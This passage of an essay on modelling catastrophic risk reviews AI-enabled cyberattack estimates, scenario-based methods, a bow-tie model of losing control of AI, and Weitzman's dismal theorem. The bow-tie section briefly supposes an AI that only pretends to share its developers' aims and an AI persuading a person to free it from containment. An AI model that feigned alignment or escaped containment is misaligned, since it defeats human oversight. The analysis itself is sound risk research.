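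SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed one of the more detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how it works, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of these, criminals break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The expected damage per year is the product of four factors:

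$$D = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

The researchers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous one worked, and multiply these to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

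The modelers first estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and an expert's review. For the step in which attackers run their own code on the victim's machines, they put the most likely value at 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. They note beside the estimate that the source material is weak.

The next stage is to estimate how much AI changes each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 approached, looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test whether AI systems can find and exploit security flaws. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably do. They then gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for the factor being estimated, and said how confident they were that the truth lay in that range. After discussing their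 answers, they estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave about 50 sets of estimates.

Murray and colleagues turn each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage, they use a PERT distribution, which is a Beta stretched to run from a lower limit $a$ to an upper limit $b$. If $m$ is the most likely value, its mean is

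$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies these values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible values for the expected annual damage. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation.

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts' results for the ransomware scenario were so lopsided that at least three quarters of the simulated values fell below the mean, which was pulled up by a minority of very high values. The team presents its numbers as illustrations and advises against using them for decisions.

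Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' distributions became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI became more capable, but the language model's did not.

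In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI seemed to reduce the risk. This was partly because the language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail, which contains the extreme losses, lowers the mean even if nothing else changes.

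### Uncertainty about an average

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which also affects the human estimates. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average damage per attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. The paper on cyberattacks says damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and the paper on the method says this probably leads to an underestimate of total risk. Both recommend modelling the tail separately.

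The true average loss includes the rare, enormous losses, which makes it very hard to estimate in practice. Suppose that damage per attack follows a Pareto law with a minimum of $100,000 and a tail index of 1.1. The true average is then $1.1 million, and half of it comes from the about one in 2,000 attacks that cost more than $100 million. As with wars and epidemics, a short record would probably contain none of these extreme cases, so an expert who relied on it would underestimate the average.

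If the tail index is 1 or below, as Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events, the average loss is infinite unless losses are capped. An expert asked for the highest plausible average still gives a finite number, so the fitted limit $b$ becomes an unintended ceiling on the average.

The simulation estimates expected annual damage, but a regulator is likely to ask about the chance of a year with extreme damage. Suppose one type of attack causes exactly $1 billion of damage every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion. If the experts were certain of these facts, the simulation would give the same result for both, a single spike at $1 billion, because it varies only what the experts are unsure about. Murray and colleagues say their method can support claims about the chance that annual damage exceeds some amount, but strictly it gives the chance that *expected*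 annual damage exceeds that amount. Finding the chance of a $100 billion year would take a second, inner simulation of how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one causes. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension and left it out to keep the model simple.

Two other simplifications make the estimate too low. The model doesn't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people, and it leaves out entirely new kinds of attack. But it also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve in response, which makes the estimate too high.

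Murray and colleagues tested their review process by changing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasoning behind them, and sending the scenario to an expert with a warning that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. The experts disagreed far more about quantities that have no such limit, which is where a fat tail would be.

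### Pairing scenario writers with underwriters

All of this assumes that somebody has thought of the scenario. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the worry that many of the worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. The historical record covers only the first group, which is nearly empty for AI catastrophes, so an analyst who used that record alone would estimate the risk as close to zero.

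Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would stay independent and repeat the process, with each round moving some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. They also think the process can correct exaggerated fears, because a vague worry may look much less likely once someone has to write down how it would happen.

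The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing in a specified direction. Insurers can answer because they have a list of the buildings they cover nearby, but no one has an equivalent list for a loss of control over AI.

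The Atlanta exercise calls for an estimate of losses, not of probability. Detail makes the losses easier to estimate but gets in the way of estimating a probability, since the chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically zero. The underwriters in *Dark Speculation* would have to decide how broad a class of events each story represents, and their choice could easily change the probability a thousandfold.

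To describe losses mathematically, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a random loss $Z_i$. If $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

The expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss, so the earlier points about unstable averages apply to $Z$. In the simplest example, $Z$ has an exponential distribution. This makes the algebra easy, but its tail gives extreme losses almost no probability, whereas a Pareto tail with the same average does not.

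Carpenter and colleagues then move to a Lévy process, a much broader family that includes the compound Poisson process and also allows steady drift and endless streams of small losses. This gives modellers more freedom in describing losses of different sizes, but it doesn't make the tail heavy by itself. A Lévy process with exponential jumps doesn't have a heavy tail, whereas a compound Poisson process already has one if its losses follow a Pareto distribution. The tail still depends on what the underwriters believe about the largest losses, and they have no beliefs about events that nobody has imagined.

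### Heavy tails from a critical point

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) tries to derive the tail of the loss distribution from theory, which would help where data and imagined scenarios are insufficient. It uses catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change suddenly when a condition changes slightly. In the model, the state of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is, depends on a control parameter $c$, such as the computing power behind the system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value $c^*$, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above $c^*$, it jumps to a dangerous state, and the loss $Y$ depends on how far it jumps. Because $c$ fluctuates at random, it sometimes crosses $c^*$.

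Perrier concludes that the losses then have a Pareto-like tail. This is true only under extra assumptions, and it can be derived in two ways.

One approach is to assume that the loss $Y$ becomes infinite as $c$ approaches the critical value $c^*$ from above, for instance that $Y = (c - c^*)^{-k}$. The loss then exceeds $y$ only if $c$ is above the critical value by less than $y^{-1/k}$. If $c$ has a smooth distribution, the chance of that is roughly proportional to $y^{-1/k}$, which is a Pareto tail with an index of $1/k$. The tail comes from the infinite loss at the critical value, so the fluctuations in $c$ can be ordinary. Oddly, this assumption implies that a system just past the critical value does more damage than one far beyond it.

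The other way is to let the loss grow as $c$ moves further past the critical value. In Perrier's main example, called a fold, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance:

$$Y \propto \sqrt{c - c^*}$$

With a fold, a loss of size $y$ requires $c$ to exceed its critical value by an amount proportional to $y^2$, and nothing becomes infinite at that value. If large values of $c$ are exponentially rare, large losses are rarer still. The losses have a Pareto tail only if $c$ has one, and their tail is lighter because its index is twice as large. Any heavy tail in the losses therefore comes from the assumption about $c$, not from the fold.

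The main theorem also has a problem. It equates the chance of a loss above $y$ with the chance that $c$ exceeds the critical value by at least a margin that shrinks to zero as $y$ grows. Taken literally, this would make larger losses at least as likely as smaller ones. When losses are infinite at the critical value, a loss above $y$ requires $c$ to fall within the margin, not beyond it.

A simpler part of the argument is sound. If a catastrophic loss can happen only when $c$ crosses its critical value $c^*$, then the chance of a catastrophic loss of any size is at most the chance of crossing. Anyone who could measure $c$ and keep it well below $c^*$ would not need to know how bad the worst case is. But nobody has yet identified such a parameter for AI, let alone its critical value.

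### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A model from June 2026 puts numbers on loss of control. It is a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in industrial safety, with possible causes on the left, the feared event in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers on either side can stop a cause from leading to the event, or the event from leading to a consequence.

The model has six causes, including an AI that rapidly improves itself and people who deliberately misuse one. For each cause, it multiplies the probability that the threat arises by the probability that every barrier fails. For example, it gives a 20% chance that an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, and failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45% for the three barriers:

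$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 2.7\%$$

Adding up the six causes and running a simulation gives a median probability of 12.8% that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is far too narrow. The simulation draws each input independently, so values that are too high tend to cancel values that are too low. But the errors are probably correlated. For instance, if aligning AI turns out to be harder than expected, it will be harder in all three pathways that rely on alignment techniques. In the model's own sensitivity test, moving just the six threat probabilities together to the bottom or top of their ranges changes the answer to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the interval. Moving every input that way gives about 4% or 30%.

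The inputs have little support. According to the notes beside them, many appear in no source and were "inferred". The 60% failure rate for keeping an AI in a sealed environment comes partly from online accounts of a role-playing game in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. Some other inputs draw on experts' overall estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the final answer's agreement with expert estimates is not independent confirmation.

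The model also reports an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and describes this as the severity if control is lost. It takes this as a sign that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. The published inputs show that the number means something else:

| Consequence | Severity | Chance that all barriers fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 8 | 22.5% | 1.80 |
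| Social and economic breakdown | 7 | 27.5% | 1.93 |
| Shortages of resources | 8 | 22.5% | 1.80 |
| Permanent lock-in of non-human values | 9 | 39.0% | 3.51 |
| Marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 10 | 22.8% | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 10 | 27.5% | 2.75 |

The products add up to about 14.1. The model's formula multiplies this total by the 12.8% probability of losing control, which gives about 1.8. The reported score is low mainly because it includes the 87% chance that people never lose control. If they did lose control, the same formula would give a score of about 14 on a scale that ends at 10, because it adds up six consequences that can occur together as if each were a separate outcome.

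Even with the arithmetic corrected, the score would be unsound, because the severity ratings only rank the consequences. The formula treats them as quantities, which makes human extinction about 1.4 times as bad as an economic breakdown. Disempowerment and extinction also share a single row, with the top severity rating of 10. The probabilities in the table are more informative than the score. Combined with the 12.8%, they imply a chance of about 2.9% that people are marginalised, disempowered or extinct because of AI by 2070. That estimate has a clear meaning, although it is only as reliable as its inputs.

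### Lower bounds and models that nobody can check

Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about the harms that any list of scenarios leaves out. If a model covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm, its total is likely to be too low, so many current methods may give something like a lower bound on the risk. This is good enough for deciding which safeguard to build first, since two models can give different estimates of the annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most effective. But a regulator who wants to know whether the risk is below an acceptable limit needs an upper bound. Even if the listed scenarios account for less than $1 billion of expected damage, the total expected damage from AI could be more than that.

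A model's total is a lower bound on the true risk only if its estimates for the scenarios it includes are not too high. SaferAI's estimates could be too high because they leave out improvements in defence. If a model omits some scenarios and overestimates others, its total could be above or below the true risk.

Researchers would normally settle such doubts by comparing a model's predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with flood models and flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is impossible for AI catastrophes, which have not occurred and which the models are meant to help prevent. They suggest partial substitutes, such as testing how much a model's result changes when an input changes, or comparing the results of several models with different structures. These tests can expose a fragile model but cannot show that a stable one is right. The bow-tie model's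 narrow interval, for example, is stable because of the way the simulation draws its inputs.

Some parts of a model can be tested. Murray and colleagues predict a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which should be large enough for security companies to notice. They also plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. If the predictions fail, the model needs revising. Successful predictions would be good evidence about how often ordinary attacks happen, but would provide very little evidence about the one attack in 2,000 that could account for half of the average damage.

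## Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists also have to account for harms without a known maximum. They use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and for years most of their models either left out extreme warming or gave it a negligible probability. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that neglecting extreme warming could make the results meaningless. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he proved that the expected cost of catastrophe grows without limit under certain conditions, a result he called the dismal theorem.

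Researchers found heavy tails for wars and epidemics by fitting curves to records. Weitzman instead starts with an ordinary bell curve, assumes that nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and shows that this uncertainty is enough to produce a heavy tail.

### What an extra unit of consumption is worth

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. $C$ is future consumption after subtracting the damage from climate change, and today's consumption equals 1. People value consumption through the function

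$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}, \qquad U'(C) = C^{-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly they dislike risk. The second formula gives marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. If $\eta$ is 2, people who have lost half of their consumption value an extra dollar four times as much as before, and people who have lost 99% value it 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility grows without limit.

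Weitzman asks how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. He uses this price, $E[M]$, as a gauge of how much uncertainty about the future costs them. It is easiest to calculate with the logarithm of consumption, $y = \ln C$:

$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight people give to the future, $f(y)$ is the probability density of $y$, and $e^{-\eta y}$ is again marginal utility. Consumption has no lowest point on a logarithmic scale, because each halving lowers $y$ by about 0.69 and, mathematically, consumption can keep halving forever.

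### When the spread is known

Suppose first that $y$ follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a known mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$. The integral is then finite:

$$E[M] = \beta \exp\left(-\eta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2\right)$$

The value today of extra future consumption is very sensitive to the spread $s$. Suppose $\eta = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and consumption typically grows by 1% a year for two centuries, so that $\mu = 2$. An extra unit of future consumption is then worth 0.03 units today if $s$ is 0.5, about 55 units if $s$ is 2, and 1.2 million if $s$ is 3. For someone who thinks $s$ is probably 0.5 but could be 3, the answer therefore depends mostly on the possibility that it is 3.

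### When people have to learn the spread from data

In Weitzman's model nobody knows $s$. People estimate it from $n$ past observations of growth, which he also interprets more loosely as the findings of $n$ scientific or economic studies. Before seeing the data, they give each value of $s$ a weight proportional to $s^{-k}$, so a larger $k$ means that they start out more confident that the spread is small. They then update these weights by Bayes' rule and average over all the bell curves that remain possible. The result is a Student-t distribution:

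$$f(y) \propto \left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n\nu}\right)^{-(n+k)/2}$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the observations. Near the middle it looks almost exactly like a bell curve. Far from the middle it falls as a power law, roughly as $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, which corresponds to a tail index of $n+k-1$. More data make the index higher, but no finite amount of data turns the tail back into that of a bell curve.

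With this distribution, the integral for $E[M]$ is infinite even if the tail index is 20 or 200, because the power law applies to the *logarithm* of consumption. If losses themselves followed a Pareto distribution, their average would be finite for any tail index above 1.

If $\eta$ is 2, each halving of consumption multiplies marginal utility by four. Marginal utility is therefore about $10^{30}$ times higher in a future where consumption has halved 100 times from its typical level than in one where it has halved 50 times. The 100-halving future is only twice as far from the middle of the distribution, so a power law with $n+k = 21$ divides the density by $2^{21}$, or about two million. Marginal utility rises by a far larger factor than the density falls, and the gap grows with every further step. With a bell curve of known spread 0.5, the same step from 50 to 100 halvings divides the density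 by more than $10^{3000}$, which far outweighs the rise in marginal utility.

Raising $n$ only lowers the consumption level at which marginal utility starts to grow faster than probability shrinks. With 20 observations, $k = 1$ and a sample standard deviation of 0.5, the quantity inside the integral falls until consumption is about 1/3,000 of today's level, then rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. At 1/3,000, someone who now spends $30 a day would have one cent. The integral is therefore infinite entirely because of futures in which consumption is too low for anyone to survive.

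Weitzman's proof works for almost any distribution of shocks, not just the normal distribution. Shocks can even have a maximum size for each value of $s$, because $s$ itself has no known maximum. Other utility functions also work, provided that aversion to proportional losses doesn't fall to zero as consumption approaches zero. One way to avoid the infinity is to assume in advance that the probability of a large $s$ falls faster than any power law. The result is then finite, but it depends on how fast the probability falls, which the data cannot determine.

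### A ceiling based on the value of life

Since people die long before their consumption reaches a 3,000th of its present level, Weitzman sets a minimum, $D$ (for "death"), and treats anything below it as equally bad, which limits the possible loss. To choose $D$, he uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people pay to avoid small risks of dying. His parameter $\lambda$ is this value as a multiple of annual consumption. If $\lambda$ is 100, a person would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

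He then sets the utility of death to zero and works out which $D$ would make people accept that trade:

$$D = \left[1 + (\eta - 1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\eta-1)}$$

With $\eta = 2$ this is $1/(1+\lambda)$. Studies of individual behaviour suggest a $\lambda$ of around 100, which gives a floor of about 1% of today's consumption. But in the climate model, $\lambda$ stands for something like the value of civilisation or of life on Earth, which Weitzman presumes to be much higher. A $\lambda$ of 1,000 gives a floor of 0.1%.

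He admits that this device is artificial and defends it only as better than the alternatives. It does make $E[M]$ finite, and it allows him to state the theorem as a limit. For any given $n$ and $k$,

$$\lim_{\lambda \to \infty} E[M \mid \lambda] = +\infty$$

For any particular $\lambda$, then, the price is finite, but the theorem shows that no amount of data can keep it bounded across all choices of $\lambda$. This result depends on fixing the amount of data before varying $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is instead held fixed while the data accumulate, the price converges to its correct value.

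Putting numbers into the formulas shows how much this depends on the amount of data. The table gives the price of one future unit, with the same assumptions as before:

| What people know about the spread | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 5 observations | 0.44 | 7.4 | 215 |
| Estimated from 20 observations | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Known exactly | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

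The choice of ceiling almost completely determines the answer with five observations but makes no visible difference with 20, where $\lambda$ would have to reach roughly 20 billion before the price doubled. The theorem is true in both cases but would change an actual cost-benefit analysis only with five observations.

Weitzman acknowledges that conventional analysis works when $n + k$ is large enough relative to $\lambda$. He argues that climate change is not such a case, because nothing like the present release of greenhouse gases has happened before. He thinks asteroid strikes are different, since astronomers know a fair amount about orbits and past collisions. This distinction is a judgement about how much evidence people have, and it can't be derived from the mathematics.

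A simpler example, also from the 2009 paper, shows the role of the ceiling without any Student-t distribution. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With $\eta = 2$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. For a catastrophe with probability $q$, the share works out as

$$\frac{q\lambda}{1 + q\lambda}$$

With the same 0.5% risk, the share is 33% if $\lambda$ is 100 and 98% if $\lambda$ is 10,000. People who agree on the probability could still disagree about whether to spend a third of everything or nearly all of it.

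Weitzman cut off the tail himself, but he objected that the finite answer then depends on where the modeller makes the cut, and nobody has a good basis for choosing. He was therefore impatient with the reply that infinities are impossible and that a sensible modeller would cut the tail off somewhere.

### The chance of 10 or 20 degrees

To apply the theorem to climate change, Weitzman needed probabilities for extreme warming. He started from climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated that this rise was likely to be between 2 and 4.5°C but could not exclude substantially higher values.

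The IPCC's report cited 22 studies, each with its own probability distribution. Weitzman took the temperature with a 5% chance of being exceeded in each distribution and averaged these to get 7°C. From the shape of the upper tails, he judged the chance of exceeding 10°C to be about 1%.

He then added an effect that these studies mostly left out. Warming releases carbon dioxide and methane from permafrost and other soils, and these gases cause more warming. The standard formula for climate sensitivity is

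$$S = \frac{1.2}{1 - g}$$

where 1.2°C is the warming from a doubling with no feedbacks and $g$ is the strength of the feedbacks. Using a study of Antarctic ice cores by Margaret Torn and John Harte, Weitzman added 0.067 to $g$:

| Chance of exceeding | Without the extra releases | $g$ before and after | With the extra releases | Figure Weitzman used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7°C | 0.83, 0.90 | 11.5°C | 10°C |
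| 1% | 10°C | 0.88, 0.95 | 22.6°C | 20°C |

His illustration therefore gives a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over roughly two centuries if greenhouse gases double from their pre-industrial level. He thought warming on this scale would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it".

Weitzman rightly called these numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". A small addition to $g$ more than doubles the 1% figure, because the formula divides by a number already close to zero. An earlier draft, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), had much lower figures. It used 18 studies and no extra releases, and assumed a 5% chance of more than 6°C and a 2% chance of more than 8°C.

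The studies are also hard to combine. Weitzman (2009), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, points out that the combined tail should be thinner than the individual ones if the studies are independent estimates of the same quantity, but fatter if they all leave out the same processes, such as methane releases. In the worked example above, 20 independent observations were enough to make the ceiling irrelevant, so 22 independent studies would be too. Weitzman's case therefore depends on the studies sharing enough data and omissions to count as far fewer than 22 independent ones.

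The same paper gives a physical reason to expect a heavy tail. Scientists commonly explain why high sensitivities are hard to rule out by saying that $g$ might be close to 1, where a small error in $g$ produces a very large error in $S$. Weitzman shows that this explanation implies a tail so heavy that the variance of $S$ is infinite.

### Emissions targets as insurance

A heavy tail changes what an emissions target is for. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares a Pareto tail with a normal one. He sets both so that climate sensitivity has a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, which makes them agree about the range scientists know best. He then calculates the chance of extreme warming if greenhouse gases settle at different levels, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent:

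| Level | Over 5°C, Pareto | Over 5°C, normal | Over 10°C, Pareto | Over 10°C, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.83% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 600 ppm | 15% | 14% | 1.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 700 ppm | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 800 ppm | 38% | 42% | 4.8% | 0.64% |

At 700 ppm the two tails give similar odds of passing 5°C, but the Pareto tail makes passing 10°C about 30 times as likely. According to Weitzman, conventional analyses typically recommended letting carbon dioxide alone approach 700 ppm. With the Pareto tail, stopping at 500 ppm instead of 700 ppm cuts the chance of passing 10°C by about three quarters. He takes this as a sign that the main purpose of a low target is to insure against catastrophe, as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen.

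How much that insurance is worth depends on the damage at 10°C. The best-known climate-economics model, William Nordhaus's DICE, assumed that warming of $T$ degrees destroys a share of output equal to

$$\frac{aT^2}{1 + aT^2}, \qquad a = 0.002388$$

Under Nordhaus's formula, warming reduces output by 1% at 2°C and only 19% at 10°C. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, people in a world 10°C hotter would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times. Weitzman notes that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. Weitzman contrasts this result with a 2010 study of heat stress, which found that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that kills after about six hours outdoors.

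In the 2009 paper he suggested an exponential alternative, in which the share of output that survives is $e^{-aT^2}$. The two curves are indistinguishable at low temperatures, and there are no data at higher ones. The next table pairs each curve with each tail, for the half of cases in which a doubling of carbon dioxide causes more than 3°C of warming. It shows the share of consumption people would give up to avoid all of the warming, with $\eta = 2$ and no economic growth.

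| Damage curve | Ceiling | Normal tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (DICE) | λ = 100 to 10,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Exponential | λ = 100 | 4% | 11% |
| Exponential | λ = 1,000 | 4% | 25% |
| Exponential | λ = 10,000 | 4% | 62% |

A heavy tail or a steeper curve alone makes only a modest difference. Together they produce Weitzman's result, in which the answer depends on the ceiling and approaches 100% as $\lambda$ rises.

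However, the largest numbers come from implausibly high temperatures. With the DICE value of $a$, the exponential curve gives a loss of 21% at 10°C, barely more than the quadratic one, and it reaches a 99% loss only at about 44°C. If warming beyond 20°C did no further damage, all three exponential figures in the Pareto column would fall to about 6%. It is more useful to debate the damage between about 5 and 15°C. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse at 10°C should reject both curves, and would then find the heavy tail alarming even without counting temperatures as high as 44°C.

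Whether wealth can make up for the damage also matters. In the usual models, warming removes a percentage of consumption, as if its main effects were higher food prices and more air conditioning. Weitzman's paper on additive damages considers a version in which warming harms things that money cannot easily replace, such as health and wild species. He calibrates both versions to a 2% loss at 2°C and asks what people would pay now to prevent 4°C of warming in 150 years. The usual version gives 0.4% of current consumption, and the additive version gives 7.5%. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the temperature.

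### A race between probability and damage

In 2011, after several years of criticism, Weitzman restated the argument with much less mathematics. He described a race in the extreme tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise. The result depends on temperatures, damages, attitudes to risk and discounting together, so a heavy tail for temperature is not enough by itself. He called infinity "a side show" that had distracted people from the real problem, which was that the results were not robust.

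Weitzman gave a rough calculation to show how hard it is to set a ceiling. Americans' choices about risk imply a value of about $10 million per statistical life, or 200 years of average income. At 800 ppm, the Pareto tail gives about a 1-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming. If 10°C of warming meant the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. With the normal tail, the same method gives a little over one year's income. He said the example had many serious flaws. The payment should be smaller because the disaster would be centuries away, but perhaps it should be much larger because the death of humanity is worse than many separate deaths.

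Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reduces the theorem to two possible futures. One is the expected climate, with consumption $\bar{C}$. The other is a catastrophe with probability $p$ and a much lower consumption $c$. The social cost of carbon, meaning what it is worth paying to avoid a small extra amount of emissions, is then proportional to

$$(1-p)\,\bar{C}^{\,1-\eta} + p\,c^{\,1-\eta}$$

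The exponent is $1-\eta$ rather than $-\eta$ because, in this version, cutting emissions raises future consumption by a percentage, which is worth less than a guaranteed unit when consumption is very low. The result therefore requires $\eta$ to be greater than 1.

Weitzman then makes the catastrophe steadily worse and less likely. Suppose $\eta$ is 2, there is a 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption, and the probability falls with the cube of $-\ln c$:

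| Consumption lost | Probability | Weight, $1/c$ | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.125% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 99.9% | 0.037% | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.016% | 10,000 | 1.6 |

The weight rises tenfold at every step, while the probability falls eightfold, then about threefold, then just over twofold, so the product grows without limit. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step, the product would shrink from 0.10 to 0.0001, and an analyst could safely ignore everything beyond the first row or two.

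Weitzman now wrote that the dismal theorem, in the infinite case, "is an absurd result!" No society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide, so something in the model had to be wrong. He suggested that the probabilities might not follow a power law all the way down, that the utility function might fail near zero consumption, or that the worst outcomes might lie so far in the future that discounting cancels them.

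Weitzman became less sure about the source of the heavy tail. In 2009 he argued that power-law tails were essentially unavoidable once people admit that they don't know the spread of the distribution. In 2013 he wrote that he had no good answer to why the probability of catastrophe should follow a power law. He thought it was enough that nobody could confidently put an upper limit on the damage from very high concentrations of greenhouse gases.

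Weitzman still warned analysts that if the tail may be heavy, they cannot justify ignoring it by saying they know little about it, because their results may depend on it more than on anything they do know. He accepted that whether the tail is heavy enough to change climate policy is an empirical question, and that evidence from past climates and economies could do little to answer it.

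## Objections to the dismal theorem and what survives them

By 2013 Weitzman was calling the infinite version of his theorem absurd, so the critics have largely won the argument about infinity. It is less clear how much the worst cases should influence policy once every number is finite. Some objections reduce that influence a good deal, while others just replace infinity with a large number that somebody has to choose.

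### Nordhaus's two conditions

Nordhaus, the Yale economist behind the DICE model, was an early critic of the theorem. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that it holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) identifies two of them. Very low consumption must be likely enough to give the distribution a fat tail, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero.

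A simplified version of the theorem shows how the two interact. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small level $c$ is proportional to $c^{\alpha}$, so that a lower $\alpha$ means a fatter tail. With marginal utility of $c^{-\eta}$, the expected value near zero is proportional to

$$\int_0 c^{-\eta}\,c^{\alpha-1}\,dc$$

which is finite only if $\eta$ is less than $\alpha$. A power-law tail is therefore not enough by itself. Weitzman's tail was far fatter than this one, because his power law applied to the logarithm of consumption.

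Nordhaus then looked for such a tail in economic history. He measured how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. About 11% of the periods included a fall of at least 15%, and about 1% a fall of more than half, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The tail index was 4.2 for all these collapses but only about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", because with an index of 3 the theorem would apply only if $\eta$ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

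That limit is correct for expected utility but seems too generous for expected *marginal* utility, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem. Expected marginal utility becomes infinite at an $\eta$ of only 3 if the index is 3, and at about 2.4 with the index for the worst collapses. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, considers both 2 and 3 well within the consensus range. The data cannot settle the matter, since the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and extrapolating from its collapse to the end of civilisation is a very large step.

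Nordhaus's objection to unlimited marginal utility is stronger. He imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the usual utility function with $\eta$ above 1, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in $10^{20}$ or far smaller. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

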